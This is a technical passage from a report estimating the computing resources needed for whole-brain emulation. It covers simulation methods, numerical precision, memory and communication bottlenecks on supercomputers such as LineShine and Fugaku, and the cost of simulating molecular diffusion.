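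Event-driven simulation should reduce the operation count less for their more complex model. Its five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons stay clock-driven and need about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so even eliminating all synaptic computation would reduce a total of 10^19 FLOP/s only twentyfold. With their lowest estimate for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, a few hundred operations per millisecond, the reduction would approach a hundredfold. A reduction of "several" orders of magnitude would require a clock-driven total well above 10^19 FLOP/s for this model.

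### Where the saving shrinks

Event-driven synapses save fewer operations when neurons fire at high rates. At 100 spikes a second, only 100 time steps separate two spikes at a synapse, and each event may take more operations than a simple step because the program has to calculate an exponential for the time elapsed. Few neurons fire that fast for long, so event-driven synapses should still reduce the operation count in most of the brain.

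Making the neurons event-driven as well is harder to justify, partly because of the queue. In a binary heap, a common queue design, the work of adding or removing an event grows with the logarithm of the number waiting. If spikes take 1.5 milliseconds to arrive and there are 10^15 events a second, 1.5 × 10^12 events are waiting at any time. A single queue of that length takes about 40 comparisons per operation, and splitting it among 10,000 processors only reduces this to about 27. At 1 spike a second per neuron, managing the queue alone takes more operations than the whole clock-driven calculation for integrate-and-fire neurons. Other queue designs take constant time per operation, but Brette and colleagues describe them as complex and the constant as large.

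Processors working in parallel also have to wait for one another. *OACM* (2026) explains that a conservative event-driven simulator can process an event only after all earlier ones, which forces connected neurons to synchronise. In a benchmark without learning, *EvtSNN*, which is event-driven, was the fastest of four simulators only on networks of hundreds of neurons. Brian2, a clock-driven simulator with 1-millisecond steps, was fastest on larger ones. That step length favours Brian2, since 0.1-millisecond steps would have required ten times as many neuron updates.

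Current flows continuously through gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between some neurons, so there are no discrete events to trigger updates. Brette and colleagues say that including gap junctions could greatly increase even the lowest possible operation count, and they leave such models out of their comparison.

The variables in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations change continuously, and no formula gives their values at an arbitrary later time, so exact event-driven simulation is not possible. In 2005, William Lytton and Michael Hines developed an approximate alternative that gives each neuron its own time step, which shortens as the voltage nears the threshold. This saves work on quiet neurons but still requires stepping through time.

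### Solving the equations for one neuron

The cost of one update, c_U, depends on the solver. Between spikes, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron follows linear equations, which have an exact solution. If y is the list of the neuron's state variables, A is the matrix describing how they influence one another and h is the time step, then

y(t + h) = e^(Ah) y(t).

The program calculates the matrix e^(Ah) once and reuses it as long as the step stays the same. This replaces a computationally demanding integral with a few multiplications. For a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a step of 0.1 milliseconds, each step multiplies a voltage's distance from rest by e^-0.01, or about 0.990. *Mapping and Validating a Point Neuron Model on Intel's Neuromorphic Hardware Loihi* credits the method to Rotter and Diesmann and describes its use in NEST, a widely used simulator.

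Even with exact integration, a simulation can shift or miss spikes. Most clock-driven programs round spike times to the nearest tick. *Perfect Detection of Spikes in the Linear Sub-threshold Dynamics of Point Neurons* (Krishnan, Porta Mana and colleagues, 2018) points out that such programs check for a threshold crossing only at the end of each time step, so they miss a spike if the voltage rises above the threshold and falls back within one step.

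Nonlinear models need approximate solvers, and greater accuracy can require many more operations. Zanichelli and colleagues give 10 to 40 operations per millisecond for a coarse run of Izhikevich's two-variable neuron, but hundreds or thousands for an accurate one. They also warn that the model's behaviour can change with the step size.

Branched neurons add a stability problem. The simplest solvers are explicit, meaning that they calculate each compartment's next voltage from the current voltages of its neighbours. If the step is too long, each correction overshoots and the errors grow without limit. For a passive dendrite, the longest safe step is roughly

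τ × (Δx/λ)²/2,

where τ is the membrane's time constant, Δx is the compartment's length and λ is the distance over which a voltage fades. With τ = 10 milliseconds, λ = 2 millimetres and compartments 10 micrometres long, the limit is 0.000125 milliseconds. That means 8 million steps a second instead of 10,000, and halving the compartments again would quadruple the number. Diffusing chemicals obey a similar limit.

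Implicit solvers avoid this by finding all the new voltages together, so each is consistent with its neighbours' new values. Solving 10,000 such equations by ordinary elimination would take about 3 × 10^11 operations per step. In 1984 Hines used the fact that a dendrite branches but never rejoins itself to reduce this number. His method starts at the tips and works inward, eliminating one compartment at a time, then fills in the voltages on the way back out. The number of operations grows in proportion to the number of compartments, to around 10^5 for 10,000 of them. This is why estimates for detailed neurons can multiply the operations per compartment by the number of compartments.

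An implicit solver can be stable with large time steps and still be inaccurate. The channels that produce a spike open in a fraction of a millisecond, so a Hodgkin–Huxley model needs steps of about 0.1 milliseconds or less with any solver.

### Time steps, spike times and learning

Brette and colleagues tested how much the step size matters by simulating one integrate-and-fire neuron four times with the same random input. Three simulations were clock-driven, with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 milliseconds, and one was event-driven. Small differences in voltage appeared quickly and usually faded, but under strong input they sometimes delayed, removed or added a spike. The neuron's long-term firing statistics did not change. In a network of 225 neurons, the step size could also determine whether a burst of synchronised firing occurred.

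The effect was larger when the synapses could learn. Under a common learning rule, a synapse strengthens if its spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it arrives just after. Suppose three spikes arrive within one time step and the first two are enough to make the neuron fire. An exact simulation strengthens the first two synapses and weakens the third, but a clock-driven one treats the spikes as simultaneous and strengthens all three. In a test neuron with 1,000 such synapses, the choice of time step changed the average firing rate and the distribution of weights, and some synapses strengthened in one simulation but weakened in another.

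For an emulation, this matters more than a few shifted spikes, because the weights presumably hold much of a person's memory. One remedy is to use shorter steps, and another is to keep the 0.1-millisecond step but record exact spike times within it. The second works if every spike takes longer than one step to reach its target. Brette and colleagues note that the program must then sort each neuron's inputs and process them in order, so the computation per update approaches that of an event-driven program.

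### Arithmetic in 64, 32 and 16 bits

Using fewer bits leaves the number of operations unchanged but reduces the energy and chip area each one needs. *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations* (Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues, 2019) puts the energy and chip area for multiplying and adding 64-bit floating-point numbers at about ten times those for 32-bit integers.

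The table below gives the relative precision of four number formats from *Reduced-Precision Stochastic Simulation for Mathematical Biology* (2026). It also gives the resulting gap between neighbouring values near 70 millivolts, a typical size for a neuron's resting voltage.

| Format | Relative precision | Gap near 70 millivolts |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10^-16 | 1.4 × 10^-14 mV |
| 32-bit | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 0.000008 mV |
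| 16-bit (fp16) | 9.8 × 10^-4 | 0.06 mV |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 7.8 × 10^-3 | 0.5 mV |

Near −67 millivolts, fp16 values are about 0.06 millivolts apart, and this gap can stop a neuron from returning to rest. For example, a neuron at −67 millivolts with a resting voltage of −70 and a time constant of 10 milliseconds should fall by 0.03 millivolts in one 0.1-millisecond step. That is just under half the gap, so rounding to the nearest value keeps the voltage at −67 on every step. A shorter time step makes the problem worse. Storing the distance from rest instead of the full voltage mostly solves it, because floating-point gaps are much smaller near zero.

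Hopkins and colleagues measured how such errors accumulate. They drove two types of Izhikevich neuron with a constant current, using 0.1-millisecond steps, and recorded how early or late the 650th spike came compared with a 64-bit run of the same solver. Besides floating-point numbers, they tested fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced. They also tested stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct, so a value three-tenths of the way to the next representable number rounds up 30 per cent of the time.

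| Arithmetic | Timing error at the 650th spike |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 3 to 30 ms |
| 32-bit fixed point, always rounding down | 10 to 356 ms |
| 32-bit fixed point, rounding to nearest | 2 to 68 ms |
| 32-bit fixed point, stochastic rounding | 1 to 4 ms on average |
| 16-bit fixed point, always rounding down | 2.4 to 23 s |
| 16-bit fixed point, rounding to nearest | 0.7 to 0.9 s, or no spikes at all |
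| 16-bit fixed point, stochastic rounding | 0.4 to 0.9 s on average |

For one solver, the 650th spike came after 69 seconds in one type of neuron and 165 seconds in the other, so an error of 30 milliseconds is well under 0.1%. The choice of rounding method mattered more than the choice between fixed and floating point. Constant current was the hardest test because nothing corrects the drift. With a decaying input, spike timing was essentially perfect in every format tested earlier.

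In networks, 32-bit arithmetic seems to be enough to preserve most spike times. *Brian2GeNN* reports a 10-second test on 16,000 Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, run on both CPUs and GPUs. In 64-bit arithmetic, every spike fell in the same time step on both. In 32-bit arithmetic, every neuron fired the same number of spikes on both, and only nine neurons had a spike whose timing differed by more than one step. The 32-bit runs were compared only with each other, so the test shows that the results are reproducible but doesn't measure their error against 64 bits.

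The evidence for 16 bits is mixed. *Spark* (2026) compared neuron models in 16-bit floating point with 32-bit runs in Brian2 and found that the spike trains agreed closely. Hopkins and colleagues got much worse results with 16-bit fixed point, where most variables had only seven bits after the binary point. The two studies used different models, inputs and measures of error, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference came from the number format.

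In *Dynamical Characteristics of Recurrent Neuronal Networks Are Robust Against Low Synaptic Weight Resolution* (2021), Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues reduced the precision of the synaptic weights and kept everything else in 64 bits. Their model of a square millimetre of cortex had about 77,000 neurons with fixed weights. Sixteen evenly spaced weight values, which take four bits to store, preserved the statistics of firing rates, regularity and correlations over 15 minutes. Two values were enough if they preserved the mean and spread of the original weights. When neurons differed in their number of inputs, one value per type of connection was enough. Individual spike times changed in every case.

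This result provides little evidence about an emulation, because the model's wiring and weights were random and no particular weight carried any information. An emulation with every synapse of a given type set to the average strength would pass the same test, even though averaging would erase whatever the brain had stored in the differences between those synapses.

### How precise an emulation needs to be

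Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues found that rounding alone can give two runs of the same model different spike times. Their clock-driven and event-driven programs followed the same learning rule and at first differed only by rounding error. Eventually this error pushed a neuron over its threshold in one program but not the other, and the spike patterns diverged. Both networks still learned their task about equally well.

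Sandberg and Bostrom's requirement that errors stay below the brain's own noise allows this kind of divergence. But unlike noise, rounding errors that always go in the same direction don't average out. In experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, rounding down made some neurons fire consistently early, which would shift the balance of a whole network however small each error was. Stochastic rounding makes the error much more like noise, and six random bits per operation worked as well as the full number of random bits. Each rounding requires extra computation unless the chip has circuits for it.

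Simulating slow changes takes more bits of precision than simulating fast ones. Suppose a synapse's weight doubles steadily over an hour. A program that updates it every 0.1 milliseconds makes 36 million additions, each about 3 × 10^-8 of the starting weight. This is less than half the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point values, so rounding to the nearest value discards every addition and the weight never changes. Updating once a second instead makes each addition 10,000 times larger, which is large enough for 32-bit floating point but still too small for 16-bit (fp16).

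So the guess that 8 bits are enough for a spike's effect at a synapse can't be extended to every variable. *Is a 4-Bit Synaptic Weight Resolution Enough?* tested weights that change with learning and found that 4 bits were enough for a network to detect synchronised inputs, and that 8 bits matched floating point, but detecting synchrony is much easier than keeping memories for years. A mixed design looks reasonable, with 16-bit arithmetic for fast signals and 32-bit arithmetic or stochastic rounding for slowly changing variables, but no one has tested it on a network whose memories could be checked afterwards.

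### Learned substitutes for detailed neurons

Training a neural network to imitate a computationally demanding neuron model can also reduce c_U. The trained network, called a surrogate, predicts the voltage at the cell body without simulating every compartment.

*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) took a detailed model of a hippocampal pyramidal neuron, kept the equations for the cell body, and replaced the dendrites with a small neural network trained to predict the current they supply. The hybrid closely matched the detailed model's voltage and ran up to ten times faster. A tenfold saving on every neuron would reduce the recalculated level 5 estimate from 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s to 1.2 × 10^20. A five-compartment model still needs far less computation, so the hybrid is useful only if it preserves something important that is lost when compartments are merged.

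Other surrogates are designed to respond more realistically. Real neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same input, and modellers usually imitate this by running many versions of a detailed model. A surrogate called NOBLE covers all the versions of one neuron with a single network. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) describes a surrogate that learned the whole range of responses for two types of inhibitory neuron, including responses to currents absent from its training data. This surrogate is slower than NOBLE and has not yet been extended to networks of neurons.

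*Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) notes that earlier surrogates often needed retraining for new inputs and had not been shown to work across the full range of behaviour, especially around the firing threshold. In a network, a small voltage error near the threshold can add or remove a spike that reaches thousands of other cells.

A surrogate trained on current injected at the cell body has not been trained on thousands of synapses acting at different places on the dendrites. It would have to accept those inputs separately, which would reduce the computational saving. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a surrogate simulates the dendrites rather than emulating them, because it matches the dendrites' output by other means. A brain model built from surrogates could still count as an emulation at the level of whole neurons if each surrogate also reproduced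 how its neuron changes with experience.

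## Memory capacity, memory bandwidth and communication between processors

An event-driven program needs about 10^16 operations to simulate one second of a human-scale spiking model. Fewer than 200 processors of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine could run that model in real time if peak speed were the only limit. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar model on LineShine and needed at least 9,216 processors to hold it in memory. With 36,864 processors, their program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the processors' peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

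A spiking model leaves much of a processor's peak speed unused because it does very little arithmetic on each number it reads from memory. Most of those numbers are synapse data, which fill the memory, and the next spike may require reading any part of them.

### The route of one spike

*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version of the NEST simulator sends spikes between GPUs. Each GPU holds a share of the neurons and every synapse that ends on them. If a neuron on one GPU has synapses on another, the second GPU keeps a numbered stand-in for that neuron and stores the synapses under that number.

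In their worked example, two neurons on GPU 0, numbers 480 and 742, fire in the same time step:

1. GPU 0 looks up both neurons in a table of stand-ins. Neuron 480 has one at position 127 in GPU 1's list. Neuron 742 has one at position 271 in GPU 1's list and another at position 113 in GPU 2's.
2. GPU 0 writes 127 and 271 into a packet for GPU 1, writes 113 into a packet for GPU 2, and sends both packets over the network.
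3. GPU 1 looks up the two positions in its own list and finds stand-ins 357 and 698.
4. GPU 1 reads the synapses filed under each stand-in. Stand-in 357 has two, onto neurons 126 and 308, with delays of 2 and 5 time steps. Stand-in 698 has one, onto neuron 243, with a delay of 3.
5. Every neuron has a ring of input slots, one for each of the next several time steps. GPU 1 adds each synapse's weight to the slot for the step when the spike is due, and the neuron uses the total when that step comes.

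The packet carries one number per spike, however many synapses the sending neuron has on the receiving GPU. This is the main reason for storing synapses with the neuron they end on. *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* adds that this arrangement lets all processors build their parts of the network at the same time. According to *CORTEX* (Lyu, Sato and colleagues, 2024), storing synapses with the sending neuron would let several processors change the same receiving neuron in one time step, so they would have to keep their copies of it consistent.

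Steps 4 and 5 cause the scattered memory access that slows spike delivery. The synapses of one stand-in are stored next to each other, but consecutive spikes usually lead to unrelated parts of the synapse list.

### Bytes per synapse

Golosio and colleagues ran networks with 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte GPU. That sets a ceiling on the size of a synapse:

64 × 10^9 bytes / 2.53 × 10^9 synapses ≈ 25 bytes.

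The true figure is lower, because the same memory also holds the neurons, the tables of stand-ins and working space. The team also built networks with 3.80 billion synapses per GPU, which lowers the upper limit to about 17 bytes per synapse. At 25 bytes each, 10^14 synapses would take 2.5 petabytes and fill about 40,000 of these GPUs. The roadmap's level 4 estimate used 8 bytes per synapse. The synapses in the team's networks have fixed weights, so a model that learns would need somewhat more memory per synapse.

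Older software used far more memory, as Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues explain in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (2014). Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses spread at random over a machine with 80,000 processors, each running eight threads. Then 98.4 per cent of the threads hold none of the neuron's synapses, and almost all the others hold exactly one. To store that one synapse, older versions of NEST used a list designed for many synapses of several types. The list took 136 bytes and the synapse 48, for a total of 184 bytes.

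The new version shrinks the list when it holds a single synapse. The overhead falls to 24 bytes, and the synapse takes 16 bytes if its weight is fixed or 24 if learning can change it. For 10^14 synapses, the total drops from 18 petabytes to between 4 and 5. Zanichelli and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that the links between processors are the key bottleneck, but the paper addresses memory capacity.

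*Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2020) gives 270 kilobytes per neuron for the same kind of network. If each neuron has 11,250 synapses, as in one of Kunkel's two benchmarks, that is 24 bytes per synapse before any overhead.

### Counting processors by arithmetic, capacity and bandwidth

The table shows how many processors a model with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 10^14 synapses would need if only one resource mattered at a time. Each synapse takes up 25 bytes, the neurons average one spike a second, and the model runs in real time with 0.1-millisecond steps.

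A LineShine processor peaks at about 60 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and has 32 gigabytes of fast memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Lyu and colleagues used the Japanese machine Fugaku, whose processors also have 32 gigabytes each, but peak at 3.07 teraFLOP/s and have a bandwidth of about 1 terabyte a second.

| Resource | Amount needed | LineShine processors | Fugaku processors |
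|---|---|---|---|
| **Event-driven synapses** | | | |
| Arithmetic | 5.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 90 | 1,700 |
| Memory capacity | 2.5 × 10^15 bytes | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.7 × 10^16 bytes/s | 12,000 | 46,000 |
| **Every synapse updated at every step** | | | |
| Arithmetic | 10^19 FLOP/s | 170,000 | 3.3 million |
| Memory capacity | 2.5 × 10^15 bytes | 78,000 | 78,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.5 × 10^19 bytes/s | 6.3 million | 24 million |

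The arithmetic rows assume six operations per neuron update and one per synaptic event, or ten per synapse per step when the program updates everything. For event-driven bandwidth, each neuron update reads and writes two 8-byte variables. A synaptic event moves more data than it uses because processors fetch memory in fixed blocks, which Cremonesi and Schürmann take to be 64 bytes. The calculation assumes that each event reads one block for the synapse and one for the input slot, then writes the second block back, for a total of 192 bytes.

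With event-driven synapses, memory capacity is the tightest limit on both machines. LineShine needs almost 900 times as many processors to store the model as to do its arithmetic.

The margin between capacity and bandwidth is smaller. An average of ten spikes a second would raise the number of processors needed for bandwidth to 55,000 on LineShine and about 210,000 on Fugaku, making bandwidth the tighter limit on Fugaku. Larger memories can also make bandwidth the tighter limit. Each LineShine processor has another 256 gigabytes of slower memory, and using all of it would cut the number of processors needed for capacity to about 8,700, below the 12,000 needed for bandwidth at the lower spike rate.

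If the program updates every synapse at every time step, memory bandwidth is by far the tightest limit. A LineShine processor takes 8 milliseconds to read its 32 gigabytes of memory once, the length of 80 time steps. Adding processors helps only if each one holds fewer synapses, so most of the memory would have to stay empty. Even a program that read one four-byte number per synapse at each step would need a million LineShine processors.

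Simulators can ease the bandwidth limit by advancing one neuron through several steps before moving to the next, so that its data stay in the processor's small, fast cache. Cremonesi and Schürmann report that leading simulators already do this. With 15 steps at a time, the number of processors needed to supply enough bandwidth for updating everything falls to about 420,000 on LineShine, which is still more than the arithmetic requires. On Fugaku it falls to 1.6 million, and arithmetic becomes the limit.

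### Operations per byte

Adding biological detail does not make arithmetic more important relative to memory traffic. Cremonesi and Schürmann counted both for three published models of cortical tissue. The figures below are for one neuron over one second of brain time, with synaptic events arriving at 1 Hz.

| Model | Operations | Data moved | Operations per byte | Memory per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
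| Point neurons, simple synapses | 2.3 × 10^5 | 1 megabyte | 0.23 | 270 kilobytes |
| Point neurons, synapses with short-term plasticity, grouped to save memory | 1.7 × 10^7 | 130 megabytes | 0.13 | 10 kilobytes |
| Detailed branching neurons | 8.5 × 10^9 | 31 gigabytes | 0.27 | 2.9 megabytes |

The most detailed model takes nearly 40,000 times as many operations as the simplest, but the number of operations per byte hardly changes. At peak, a LineShine processor can do about 15 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so a program that does 0.23 operations per byte can use at most 1.5 per cent of the processor's arithmetic capacity. That is close to the 1 per cent that Feng and colleagues achieved with a different program and model.

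Cremonesi and Schürmann predicted that all three models would use up an Intel server processor's memory bandwidth before all its cores were busy. For the simplest model, delivering spikes is the slowest part. The processor can request data for several spikes at once, so delivery speed depends mainly on how many requests it can keep open.

Multiplying the last row by 86 billion neurons gives about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, somewhat below the recalculated level 5 estimate of 1.2 × 10^21. The memory comes to 250 petabytes, roughly ten times the level 5 figure. Both totals are probably too high for a whole brain, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum and many of these are far smaller than the cortical cells in the model.

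Hardware trends are making the imbalance worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about 3.0 times every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6 times and the bandwidth between chips 1.4 times. Over ten years, these rates compound to increases of about 240 times in arithmetic speed, 10 times in memory bandwidth and 5 times in bandwidth between chips.

Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004, or about a quarter of a byte per FLOP/s. El Capitan has 540 times as much memory but is 42,400 times as fast, so it has 0.003 bytes per FLOP/s. The event-driven model in the first table needs about half a byte per FLOP/s to run in real time. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes could hold two copies of the model's synapses, but running both in real time would leave nearly all of its arithmetic capacity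 unused.

### Sending many small messages

The volume of spike traffic appears manageable. In the worst case, every synapse of a neuron is on a different processor, so each of the 10^14 synaptic events a second requires its own four-byte message. Divided among 78,000 processors, this traffic is about 5 gigabytes a second per processor, and LineShine's network connections can carry 100 gigabytes a second per processor.

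Processors would exchange messages too small to use the network's full bandwidth. With about 6 billion pairs of sending and receiving processors and only 10^10 synaptic events in each time step, an average pair would exchange one or two spikes per step. Feng and colleagues measured an average message of 357 bytes in their whole-brain simulation, but network links approach full speed only with packets of about 4 to 8 kilobytes. At 357 bytes, a link runs at about 4.4 per cent of its bandwidth, which would reduce LineShine's 100 gigabytes a second to 4.4, slightly less than the worst case requires.

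A simulation can route spikes through intermediate processors, which combine messages going the same way into larger packets before sending them on.

Biological delays let processors exchange spikes less often than every time step. A spike takes time to travel down an axon, so the model assigns every connection a delay, and no spike can affect another neuron before the shortest delay has passed. In Kunkel's benchmark the delay is 1.5 milliseconds, so processors can calculate 15 steps of 0.1 milliseconds before they have to exchange spikes.

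Most connections have delays longer than the minimum. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the delay averages 76 time steps and ranges from 1 to 354. At each step, the program first sends the spikes that are due immediately. It then uses any spare network capacity to send spikes that are due later, unless too many packets are still in transit. A spike that arrives early waits in the receiving processor's memory until its delay has passed, so sending it early doesn't change the simulation's results.

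The whole scheme made the simulation 59 to 262 per cent faster than it was with standard communication routines. Part of the gain came from sending spikes only to the processors where they were needed, because the standard routine sent every spike to every processor, which then discarded the irrelevant ones. Lyu and colleagues use the delays differently, with one thread in each process handling communication while the others process earlier spikes that are now due.

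These methods hide communication delays only while processors have enough calculation to do in the meantime. When Feng and colleagues spread a half-brain model over 36,864 processors, each processor had less to calculate and parallel efficiency fell to 71 per cent, an early sign of the limit that message delays place on speed. More detailed neuron models ease the problem because they take longer to calculate but send no more spikes.

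The brain's real wiring should also reduce memory use and communication, because most cortical connections are short and only a limited fraction of neurons project to distant areas. Golosio and colleagues suggest handling nearby and long-range connections differently, and Lyu and colleagues already place each brain area on its own group of processors. An emulation could do the same, and should then store fewer stand-ins and send fewer spikes than a randomly wired network of the same size.

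### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

Feng and colleagues saved most of their memory by not storing synapses. Their program draws each neuron's targets, weights and delays from probability distributions, using a random-number generator that always produces the same sequence from the same seed (starting number). When a neuron fires, the program computes the seed from the neuron's identity and a few other stored values, regenerates the same synapses, uses them once and discards them.

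They tested the memory savings on a model covering 0.78 per cent of the brain's regions. Leaving out index entries for neurons with no local targets cut memory use to 65 per cent of the original. Regenerating synapses instead of storing them cut it to 21.8 per cent, and they report a negligible effect on running time. According to Golosio and colleagues, the human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues also avoids storing individual synapses.

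An emulation of a scanned brain could use the compressed index but not the regeneration. A seed can reproduce only wiring that the generator made, and no known rule would generate the connections in one particular person's brain. Regeneration also works only if synapses never change, so the model could not learn. The memory figures from *CerebroSim* are therefore of little use for estimating how much memory an emulation would need. The 25-byte ceiling is more relevant, because Golosio and colleagues store every synapse individually.

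Even the program by Golosio and colleagues relies on random wiring while it builds the network. The sending and receiving GPUs use random number generators with the same seed, so both produce the same list of stand-ins for remote neurons without exchanging a message. For a scanned brain, the GPUs would have to read the connections from a file, which Golosio and colleagues leave to future work. This would lengthen the start-up but need not slow the simulation afterwards.

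Stored wiring can still take less than 25 bytes per synapse. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Because the order of a neuron's targets doesn't matter, an efficient code could reduce this to about 28 bits per target for a neuron with 1,160 synapses, the average in this model. With an 8-bit weight, each synapse would take 4.5 bytes and the whole model about 0.45 petabytes, or less if the code exploited the fact that most connections are short. Decoding the list whenever a neuron fired would require extra arithmetic, but these processors have spare arithmetic capacity. The saving would shrink if each synapse also needed its own delay or variables for learning.

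## The cost of simulating molecules and diffusion

A computer running a spiking model runs out of memory long before it runs out of processing power. Simulating the chemistry inside cells requires more of both, and how much more depends mostly on how the program represents molecules. The roadmap's totals for levels 6 to 10 range from 10^25 to 10^43 FLOP/s, and estimates for the same chemistry can differ by almost as much depending on the method.

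### Five ways to compute a reaction

Calmodulin is a protein that helps to start the strengthening of a synapse when calcium binds to it. The cheapest way to model the binding is to treat a piece of the cell as a well-stirred liquid and store only concentrations. If c is the concentration of calcium, m that of free calmodulin and b that of the bound form, the law of mass action gives

db/dt = k₁cm − k₂b,

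where k₁ and k₂ are measured constants. Each reaction takes a few operations per step. This method serves levels 6 and 7, which need the concentrations of metabolites and proteins in each compartment. It assumes that molecules wander freely and collide at random. As Sandberg and Bostrom point out, crowding and anchoring to membranes can violate that assumption, though modellers can partly correct for this by adjusting the equations.

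A reaction-diffusion program divides the cell into small cubes called voxels, each with its own chemical concentrations. At every time step, it computes the reactions inside each voxel and the diffusion between neighbouring voxels. Level 9, which adds the positions of protein complexes, needs at least this much spatial detail.

When molecules are few, a program can count them instead. The Gillespie algorithm adds up the rates of all the reactions that could happen next to get a total rate a. It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1, jumps ahead by −ln(u)/a seconds, picks one reaction with a probability proportional to its rate, and updates the counts. The amount of computation grows with the number of reactions that occur. The algorithm suits levels 7 and 8. It also works on a grid if a molecule's hop to the next voxel is treated as another reaction, as in the simulator STEPS.

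Particle methods store the position of each molecule, move it a random distance at each step and check whether it has met a molecule it can react with. MCell, a program often used to simulate synapses, uses this approach, which is suited to level 9 and the less demanding version of level 10.

The full version of level 10 is molecular dynamics, which calculates the forces on all atoms and uses Newton's laws to move them. Most of these atoms are in water molecules, which, according to *Multiscale Modeling Primer* (2025), account for most of the computation.

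Simulation methods differ greatly in how much time one step covers. *Recent advances in modeling and simulation of biological phenomena* (Mathur, Miranda and Nunes-Alves, 2026) compares recent simulations of crowded cell interiors. The all-atom simulations took steps of about 0.002 picoseconds and covered at most 35 microseconds, with 10 to 14 large molecules. A method that used rigid proteins and no water took steps of 20 nanoseconds, ten million times longer, and covered 200 microseconds with up to 12,981 proteins. But its developers needed diffusion rates from earlier molecular dynamics simulations to know how much time a step represented.

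### A brain on a 50-nanometre grid

Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bulbs joined to a dendrite by a narrow neck. Spine necks and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so a grid that follows the shape of a neuron needs voxels of roughly that size. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres then contains

1,200 / (5 × 10^-6)³ ≈ 9.6 × 10^18 voxels.

The length of a step depends on how fast molecules spread. For a diffusion constant D of 200 square micrometres a second, about right for a free calcium ion, and a voxel width dx, the longest safe step of a simple explicit solver is

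dx²/(6D) = 0.05²/(6 × 200) ≈ 2.1 × 10^-6 seconds.

A longer step would move more molecules out through a voxel's six faces than the voxel holds. The program therefore takes 480,000 steps for each second of brain time. With ten chemical species, and ten operations per species per step, the total is

9.6 × 10^18 × 4.8 × 10^5 × 10 × 10 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP/s.

Ten operations is a low assumption, because diffusion alone takes about nine to add up six neighbours, compare the sum with the centre and scale the difference. Storing the concentrations as 32-bit numbers takes 380 exabytes, about 70,000 times El Capitan's fast memory. The arithmetic requires about 260 million times the machine's measured 64-bit speed, so it is now a tighter limit than memory.

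The calculation also treats concentration as varying smoothly, a flaw that more computing power would not fix. At a concentration of one micromolar, typical of many signalling molecules, a 50-nanometre voxel contains 0.075 molecules on average, so a smoothly varying concentration means little. A program that counted molecules would be more accurate and need less computation.

### Coarser voxels, longer steps and fewer places

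Doubling the width of a voxel cuts the number of voxels by a factor of eight and allows time steps four times as long, so the operation count falls by a factor of 32. The table gives results for other widths, with the same ten species and 32-bit numbers.

| Voxel width | Voxels | Longest step | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nm | 9.6 × 10^18 | 2.1 microseconds | 4.6 × 10^26 | 380 exabytes |
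| 100 nm | 1.2 × 10^18 | 8.3 microseconds | 1.4 × 10^25 | 48 exabytes |
| 500 nm | 9.6 × 10^15 | 0.21 ms | 4.6 × 10^21 | 380 petabytes |
| 1 micrometre | 1.2 × 10^15 | 0.83 ms | 1.4 × 10^20 | 48 petabytes |
| 10 micrometres | 1.2 × 10^12 | 83 ms | 1.4 × 10^15 | 48 terabytes |

Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for the number of voxels in a slightly larger brain, but their worked example has an error. It lists 1.4 × 10^18 voxels for a width of 10 micrometres, where the formula gives 1.4 × 10^12. The listed number matches a width of 100 nanometres.

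Chemicals that spread widely between cells can be simulated with coarse voxels, and they take much less compute than the chemistry inside neurons. Nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes, can travel 100 to 200 micrometres from where a cell releases it, so 10-micrometre voxels would capture most of its effect. Dopamine from a single release reaches about 20 micrometres. Simulating ten such chemicals with 5-micrometre voxels would take about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the 2025 estimate for a clock-driven spiking model.

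An implicit solver removes the stability limit on the time step, as it does for voltages. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds would cut the number of steps on the 50-nanometre grid by a factor of 48. But voxels in a three-dimensional grid connect in loops, so the elimination method that works for branching dendrites fails, and the solver must usually pass over the grid several times per step. If it needs ten passes, the total computation falls by a factor of only about five.

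Simulating the chemistry only at synapses saves more compute. A spine head of 0.1 cubic micrometres fills 800 voxels, and 150 trillion spine heads occupy 15 cubic centimetres, an eightieth of the brain, which reduces the total to 6 × 10^24 FLOP/s. If each synapse receives one spike a second and the program simulates its chemistry for only the next 100 milliseconds, a tenth of the synapses are active at any moment, and the total drops to 6 × 10^23 FLOP/s.

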